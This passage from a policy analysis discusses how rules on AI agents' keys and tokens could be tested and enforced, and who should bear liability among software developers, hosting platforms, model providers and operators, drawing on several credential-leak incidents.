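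A rule for agents could require any company that stores other people's keys to tell the owners, within a day, which keys an intruder may have read and when. To test compliance, an auditor could open 50 accounts at the platform, put a fake key in each, and have an approved tester read 20 of the keys. The platform passes if those 20 accounts receive accurate notices in time. This would test the platform's email list and its monitoring, which at Zeabur missed both breaches.

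Warnings sent sooner tend to be less accurate. Zeabur's first warning in August understated the breach, and a rule that punished unnecessary warnings would encourage such understatement. A broad warning like Northflank's creates more work for customers but leaves fewer stolen keys in use. The rule could accept a broad warning at first if a more precise notice follows.

### Where the comparison with devices fails

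In some ways agents are easier to regulate than cameras. A service can usually cancel a leaked key for every copy at once, which no maker can do with a key in a router's firmware. Operators also have more reason to act than camera owners did, because a company whose AI key is stolen is billed for the thief's use. This incentive is weaker for tool tokens, because if a thief uses one to steal a customer database, the customers bear much of the harm.

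Software that operators run themselves is closer to a router, because the maker can publish a safe version but the old one keeps running until each operator upgrades. If a former employee set up an installation as a trial, there may be nobody monitoring it.

A device is also complete when it is sold, so an inspector can buy one and test it. An agent has no equivalent point of sale, because the retailer assembles its own from a model, a gateway, some skills and a set of keys, then starts and stops copies all day. A fleet that passes an audit could share a key the next day if a hurried engineer reuses one. Tests before release can check software for default and example keys, but the rules on separate secrets and rotation would need repeated or automatic checks while the agents run.

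Many of the shared secrets come from users rather than makers, because people give agents their own passwords and login cookies. A ban on default keys would not address this practice. NIST's staff consider it harder to prevent among consumers than in companies, since a website may be unable to tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer. They think it will continue until the secure method is also the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials for agents that link to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

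Agents can also do more than cameras. A hijacked camera could send traffic and expose video from one place. An agent may be able to make payments, change a company's code and write to customers in the company's name, so the same number of compromised units can do much more harm. This supports stricter rules for agents with such powers than for cameras. The strictest limits on token lifetime and rotation could apply to tokens that can spend, delete, publish or change permissions, while an agent that only looks up the weather could keep a simple key.

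None of the six rules addresses shared model weights, which regulators would have to deal with through limits on what agents may do.

### Who should carry the duty?

Device laws can usually hold a manufacturer responsible. For an agent, the responsible party might be the project that wrote the software, the platform that hosts it, the company that provides the model or the business that operates it.

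The argument for holding the operator responsible starts with its control over the keys. The retailer decides how many agents use a key, what the key can do and when to replace it, and LiteLLM's developers can see none of this on the retailer's machines. The retailer also profits from the agents. LiteLLM's policy of not treating set-up mistakes as flaws follows this reasoning. The example key seems to support it too, since The Hacker News notes that changing the key closes every route in Wiz's report that depends on having it. A named person could also be made responsible for the risk. Surace, a security commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, wants every agent to have a human owner who approves what it can do.

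This case is stronger for volunteers, because code they give away brings in no income to pay an auditor or a fine. If the law treated them like a camera company, they would have good reason to stop publishing, and users might turn to a copy that nobody repairs.

A software developer, however, can prevent some mistakes far more easily than anyone else. Legal economists call such a party the least-cost avoider and often argue that it should be liable. One change to LiteLLM's installer protects every new user, whereas a warning works only if each of thousands of operators finds and understands it. According to The Hacker News, LiteLLM's master key was also the switch that turned authentication on, a design choice that operators did not make. Someone from Atsign, which develops identity software for agents, commented on the NIST staff's post that people share keys because it is the fastest way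 to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon, and that guidance will not change this. Atsign has a commercial interest in this view, but the record of factory passwords supports it.

The argument for putting the duty on hosting platforms is that customers cannot see or control how a platform protects their keys. Railway's customers, for example, could not know how widely the build servers' credential worked. Only the platform can separate its customers' keys, watch for intruders and report a theft. The platforms can reply that customers choose which keys to store, and often store ones with far more power than the program needs. A platform also cannot cancel a customer's OpenAI key. Heavy duties might drive out small platforms and leave more keys with a few large ones, making those bigger targets.

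There are few model providers, so a rule that covers them would affect most agents. Providers could make new keys expire by default, set a low spending limit until the customer raises it, and ask for confirmation when a key suddenly sends requests from a new country. They already offer workload identity, and making it the normal choice would spare each operator from learning about it. But providers see only requests, and a key that sends 1,000 requests a minute may belong to 1,000 agents or to one busy program. Providers also have no control over tokens for other services, such as the Salesforce tokens that attackers stole from Drift. If every old key expired on one date, programs that no one maintains would stop working.

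Each of these arguments best supports a different rule, so the rules need not all fall on one party. The software's developer can prevent the use of default and example keys. The issuer of a token, often a model provider or an identity service, can state how long it lasts. The operator can give each instance a separate secret and prove that it can replace those secrets, and a platform that stores keys can warn their owners. ETSI's EN 304 223 already divides its requirements among developers, system operators and those who look after data. A company with several roles would have the duties of each. LiteLLM, for example, publishes a gateway and also ran the agent platform whose master key leaked.

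Dividing the duty makes it easier for each party to blame another. If the retailer's customers lose money, the retailer may blame the platform, which may blame a flaw in free software. In a summary of two industry groups' comments to NIST, Kotz writes that organisations must be able to reconstruct what happened and assign responsibility when an agent's identity is compromised or misconfigured. That requires logs that identify the individual agent, which agents sharing a key cannot provide. A law could make the operator liable to its own customers first and let it recover the cost from whichever supplier failed in its duty, so that a customer with a missing refund would not have to find out whose key had leaked.

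The Cyber Resilience Act exempts volunteers who publish free software, but it requires a company that builds the software into a product it sells to check the parts it uses. Under such a rule, a volunteer could still publish a gateway with an example key, but a company that sold the gateway as part of its own product would have to remove the key. An operator that downloaded the free version directly would have to do the checking itself, because no manufacturer would be responsible for it.
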